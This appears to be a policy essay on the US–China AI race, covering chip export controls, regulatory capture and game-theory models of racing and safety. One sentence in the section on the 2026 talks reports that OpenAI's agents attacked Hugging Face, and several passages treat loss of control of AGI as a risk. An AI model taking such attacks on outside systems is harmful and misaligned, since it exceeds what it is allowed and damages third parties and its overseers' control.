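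Abiri makes a broader case for regulation. He calls giving up oversight to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules seriously slow innovation, and speed without safeguards improves security, all of which he rejects. On the first, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But a gap in test scores does not measure how many months behind a country is, and a leader with a small margin may have more reason to fear delay. On the second, much of the research he draws on concerns environmental rules, which industries had years to absorb, while an AI company might have only weeks.

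Some rules could even lengthen America's lead. California's SB 53 makes large developers disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft, and tags that report a chip's location would help stop smuggling. By Alexander's figures, letting China buy advanced American chips would affect America's lead far more than any safety test now under discussion. He cites projections from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that such sales could cut America's advantage in newly added computing power from 10–30 times to about two times.

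Having no settled rules also has drawbacks. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that without an orderly process the government would respond hastily to a dangerous model. In June, the Commerce Department suddenly issued an order against Anthropic's models. Trump had signed his own order ten days earlier, so the new review process had hardly had time to start.

### The charge of regulatory capture

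Opponents of regulation make a similar charge about motives. In October 2025 Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when companies bend rules to their own advantage, for example by making them too expensive for new competitors to follow.

The charge is plausible. A company that spends billions can easily afford a $25 million testing programme that could ruin a start-up. In 2023 Altman asked Congress for an agency to license the most capable models, and licensing is a classic way to keep competitors out. Anthropic already does much of what the proposed rules would require, so complying would cost it less than it would cost a careless rival. Its gift to Public First is also what one would expect from a company that wanted friendly regulators.

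If safety rules mainly protected established companies, though, those companies should welcome them. But Meta, one of the largest, has spent heavily to oppose state AI laws, and OpenAI's Brockman helped fund Leading the Future. The California and New York bills apply to the biggest developers, so they spare most start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups, might sincerely fear that the rules would reach them later, but that is a prediction.

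The charge also applies to only some of the people who give warnings. Days before the postponed signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters urged the president to make testing of advanced models mandatory. They distrust Silicon Valley and have no AI models to protect, though attacking an unpopular industry may help them politically. Transformer describes Sacks, who opposes rules on AI, as an investor in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. His position fits his reported investments as well as export controls fit Anthropic's business.

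Both sides have something to gain, so it is more useful to read the rules and see who pays, who is exempt and who decides. By that standard, the clearest risk of capture in the May draft was the government's power to help choose "trusted partners" for early access to new models. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that this would let officials pick winners, with a classified test used to determine which models the process covered. Congress could reduce that risk while keeping the review by publishing the criteria for choosing partners and letting excluded companies appeal.

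## The US chip controls and whether acting on the race claim strengthened the race

Much of the argument about losing to China has been about rules the United States might adopt at home. In October 2022 the US government acted against China directly by restricting sales of advanced chips and chip-making tools. These export controls are the best available test of whether a race claim can be self-fulfilling, because they began on a known date and four years of Chinese behaviour have followed.

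### What the rules restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) sets out the original rules. Companies needed a licence to sell China advanced computing chips or anything meant for a Chinese supercomputer. They also needed one to supply Chinese factories that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below (smaller numbers mean newer generations) or more advanced memory chips. The US government would normally refuse licences for factories owned by Chinese companies. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories, so the rules restricted China's access to expertise as well as equipment.

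Officials said China used these chips to build weapons, speed up military planning and watch its own citizens. One of them added that China "seeks to become a world leader in artificial intelligence by 2030". The announcement did not mention AGI, and ChatGPT came out almost two months later.

The race claim behind the rules was milder than Altman's or Helberg's. Three weeks before the rules, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) named computing, including AI, as one of three families of technology that would matter most in the coming decade. He wanted America to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", and officials cited this aim when explaining the rules, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022).

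Triolo's article in The Cairo Review lists the later rounds of tightening of the chip controls, and Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how the Trump administration then began to change course.

| When | What changed | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First rules on chips, supercomputers and chip-making tools | Tighter |
| 2023 | New limits that covered chips Nvidia had redesigned for China | Tighter |
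| December 2024 | More Chinese companies and more tools added | Tighter |
| January 2025 | A worldwide system for controlling access to AI chips | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Ban on Nvidia's H20, another chip designed for China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Withdrawal of the worldwide system | Looser |
| Summer 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser |
| December 2025 | Sales of the more powerful H200 allowed under certain conditions | Looser |

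### What a self-fulfilling effect would look like

By Biggs's definition, the race claim was self-fulfilling only if China would have raced less had Washington not believed it. Nobody can rerun the past four years without the controls, but some signs would be more likely if the controls made China race harder. China would spend more on chips than its earlier plans can explain, and its companies would switch to Chinese chips that they would otherwise have rejected. Chinese officials would talk more about dominance or AGI, and people who argued for safety would lose influence. Loosening the controls might also reverse some of these changes.

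China could also hurry to make its own chips without hurrying to build superintelligence. Evidence of the first is much easier to find.

### Chips before and after 2022

China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. The Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, aimed to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers in advanced manufacturing, and a plan to lead in AI followed in 2017. The Commission's figure of more than $150 billion in state-led chip investment covers the period since 2014, so it cannot show whether spending increased after 2022. China's purchase of $42.5 billion of foreign chip-making equipment in 2023 looks more like a reaction to the controls, because companies stock up when they fear losing a supplier. But building factories under the older plans would also have required large purchases.

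Huawei also had reasons to seek independence before 2022. A US law for the 2019 financial year had already stopped US government agencies from buying its equipment. Triolo describes Huawei's continuing effort to rebuild China's entire supply chain for AI chips. The controls may have made Huawei try harder, but according to Anthropic's figures, Huawei's chips were still far from replacing what China could no longer buy.

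People who say the controls backfired usually cite DeepSeek. Phenomenal World argues that the company either innovated without American chips or got them illegally, and that the controls failed either way. But DeepSeek could also buy some American chips legally. The 2022 rules restricted chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower connections, and sold it to China until the 2023 rules restricted it too.

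In early 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China, that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips, citing an unconfirmed estimate by SemiAnalysis. He said some were H800s and around 10,000 were H100s, which DeepSeek could have got only by smuggling or through another country. DeepSeek's results with this mixture are weak evidence about what a strict ban would do.

DeepSeek's efficiency can also be explained without the controls. Amodei said that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, and that DeepSeek's model was roughly on this trend. At that rate, a company that trained an equally good model nine months after a rival would pay about a third as much. As a competitor, Amodei had a reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement, but costs were falling across the industry.

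### How China reacted when the controls loosened

The clearest sign that American words changed Chinese behaviour came in 2025, after Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, persuaded President Trump to allow H20 sales to China again. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, then said on television that America wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". According to Phenomenal World, the remark angered Chinese officials, who quickly told developers not to buy the H20 and to use Chinese chips or older hardware. A few weeks later, China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips.

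If the controls alone had driven China towards its own chips, relaxing one should have weakened that drive. Beijing may have learned from the earlier bans that America could cut off supplies at any time, so that relaxing a control did not undo their effect. Or it may have wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers all along and used Lutnick's remark as an excuse. The speed of the response suggests that the remark had some effect, but China already seemed inclined to respond this way, given its 2015 plan.

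China also retaliated by restricting its own exports. By May 2025 it had banned some exports of critical minerals, and in October it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which many industries need. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American controls lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. The mineral restrictions fit this description, although China was also fighting American tariffs at the time.

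There is much less evidence that the controls set off a race for AGI. Phenomenal World put China's expected AI spending in 2025 at $98 billion, compared with $320 billion by four American companies. Many new Chinese data centres were underused, and Xi Jinping was trying to slow investment, which a government that felt forced into an all-out race would hardly have done. Chinese officials wrote more about AGI and its dangers in 2026, but AI had become far more capable by then, which explains the change at least as well as the 2022 controls do.

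The evidence about Chinese safety advocates is also thin. The participant at the 2025 Shanghai conference who said things had become very hard for these advocates was responding to the Trump administration's race language, not to the chip controls. Triolo argues that American policy has blocked progress on international safety rules. The controls may have made cooperation harder, but it continued. China joined the agreement on AI risks in Britain 13 months after the first controls, and in February 2025 Triolo attended a meeting in Paris where China presented a new network of AI safety organisations.

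The controls probably strengthened China's existing drive for independence in chips, and they contributed to a trade conflict. The claim that they pushed China into a race for AGI remains unproved.

### The case that the controls reduced racing

In 2017 Amodei warned that an AI race between America and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", as Triolo points out. Amodei told ChinaTalk that his support for export controls was consistent with this worry, because America might spend six months of a two-year lead on making its AI safe.

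Part of his argument was that smugglers could get tens of thousands of chips into China, but a million would cost tens of billions of dollars, and purchases that large are much easier to stop. He also thought China would probably match American chips in 10–15 years, while the critical period for AI would come by 2030 at the latest.

Later estimates support the claim that the controls matter for computing power. China was already behind in 2022, so the controls cannot account for all of the ninefold American advantage that Parrack estimated. The Institute for Progress's estimates of how much chip sales would shrink that advantage are projections, but even half the projected effect would be large.

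It is less clear that a longer lead reduces racing. American companies kept increasing spending while they were ahead. Anthropic did delay a new model by six weeks in November 2026, but a few months earlier it had been warning that China was catching up, so a growing lead can't explain the delay.

Game theory partly supports the defence. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races to deploy risky technologies, finds that a country that is far less capable than the leader, or only moderately hostile to it, will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. However, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites a model in which a wider gap makes a race safer when hostility is low and more dangerous when it is high. The controls may have increased both the gap and the hostility.

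### When accurate information makes a race more dangerous

The clearest model of how these two effects compete also gives a reason for caution about publishing information. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely, and then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

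A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity and ranges from 0, when the team does not care who wins, to 1, when it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of almost s − Δ. Letting the leader win would give it (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The leader can therefore choose safety up to Δ/e before the second team would do better by overtaking it. With maximum enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.8 allows safety of 0.8 and leaves a 20% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.2 leaves an 80% chance.

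The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or each other's capability. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, and teams that know both capabilities take risks if the two are close. When enmity is lower, sharing information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability, as in the last row.

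People should still be able to discuss what rivals can do, because an accurate report makes the race safer if it shows that a rival is far behind, and more dangerous only if it shows that the rival is close. Exaggerating a rival's progress can do the most harm. If the leader is ahead by 0.8 but believes a warning that its lead is only 0.2, it will cut its safety to 0.2, and the chance of disaster will rise from 20% to 80%. Correcting the exaggeration would then make everyone safer.

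An analyst who finds that China really is close has a harder choice. Publishing the finding could lead American companies to take more risks, but Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements. EA Forum's *AI race* adds that even publicising the result that ignorance is safer might encourage teams to be secretive. The analyst could reasonably publish the estimate with its margin of error and say how much of the American lead would be left if companies took more care.

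The model gives no reason to suppress risk warnings, because it assumes every team already knows exactly how dangerous it is to cut safety. In reality, companies and governments disagree about this, and a good risk warning could persuade them to be more careful.

Several other assumptions are doubtful. AI companies know a lot about their own models, so they can't be in the table's safest column. Another assumption is that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck by varying how decisive a small lead is. In their formula, a lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and 98% when it is 20. They find that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. The danger of accurate race warnings therefore depends partly on whether a small lead in AI would settle the contest, which is one of the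 least certain parts of the case for racing.

They also find that a race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's choices affect safety. That probably applies to AI, since a company in second place could also lose control of a powerful model.

The limit on safety, Δ/e (lead divided by enmity), shows why both sides of the debate over export controls could be right. Suppose America starts with a lead of 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, which limits its safety to 0.6. Controls then widen the lead to 0.45 but raise enmity to 0.9. The limit falls to 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 50% even though China is further behind. In this model, controls make the race safer only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. A remark like Lutnick's raises enmity without widening the lead.

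### RAND's two games

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) criticises Armstrong and colleagues for leaving out the incentives that lead countries to invest. In its model, each of two countries chooses a normal pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of dangers such as losing control of AGI. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other has a smaller chance, x.

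A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than the loss, both countries will accelerate whatever they expect from each other, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is larger, they are in a coordination game. Both can safely keep to the normal pace, but a country that expects the other to accelerate will accelerate too, because it will lose c either way.

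A race claim can be self-fulfilling only in the coordination game, as in the earlier two-player game between countries A and B. Suppose first place is worth 100, second place is worth 40, x is 0.2 and the cost is 25. Accelerating alone gains 18, so this is a coordination game. Each country should keep to the normal pace if it thinks the probability that the other will do so is above 18/25, or 72%.

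| What the country comes to believe | Gain from accelerating alone | Cost | Confidence in the rival needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 18 | 25 | 72% |
| Second place is worth only 5 | 28.5 | 25 | Restraint never pays |
| The cost is 40 | 18 | 40 | 45% |
| Both | 28.5 | 40 | 71% |

In the second row, the race claim alone turns the coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. With these invented numbers, believing an alarm that combines the race claim with a risk warning leaves someone in almost the same position as before.

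Abraham and colleagues also consider a version of the game with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round and countries benefit from ordinary AI progress until it does. Even when the one-round game is a prisoner's dilemma, restraint can last if it yields more than accelerating does before AGI arrives. The sooner AGI is likely to arrive, the larger that advantage has to be. If accelerating alone brings a gain of 18 and a loss of 10, restraint has to yield about 0.9 more per round when AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and 8 more when the chance is 50%. A forecast that AGI is imminent can therefore make restraint harder, even without any reference to China.

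The model assumes that the two countries are equally placed and agree about the benefits and dangers, but neither is true of America and China. Chip controls are meant to make the countries unequal, and if only one government fears losing control of AGI, the two may be playing different games. According to the report, coming second could also be an advantage, because the second country can learn from the first. Steve Hsu's contacts in China seemed to expect this in 2024.

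*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later RAND paper (Root, 2026), starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation between America and China would bring the most economic growth, but each country does best by sabotaging the other. Neither paper can establish that a race is inevitable, because the result depends on payoffs that nobody has measured and that governments may come to see differently.

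### The talks of 2026

In early 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that America and China would race by default and that he was fairly sceptical about cooperation. He had heard that Chinese officials showed little interest when an American delegation came to discuss AI safety. He thought very strong evidence of danger to both countries might change this. The two governments were talking by the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

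After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. When the two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, Trump afterwards gave no details of the "joint guardrails" he had announced, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

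The two governments did not announce any limits on training, or any way to check on each other. Both could have made the same statements while planning to race, so the talks are weak evidence of restraint. The talks do count against the idea that rivalry, or the chip controls, makes all cooperation impossible. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The arms race continued, but neither country wanted the other to lose control of its weapons.

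The incident channel could do something similar for AI. In the coordination game, each country needs reason to believe that the other is holding back, and general promises provide very little. If China or the United States used the channel to report an embarrassing failure in one of its own systems, the other would have better evidence of restraint than either summit produced.
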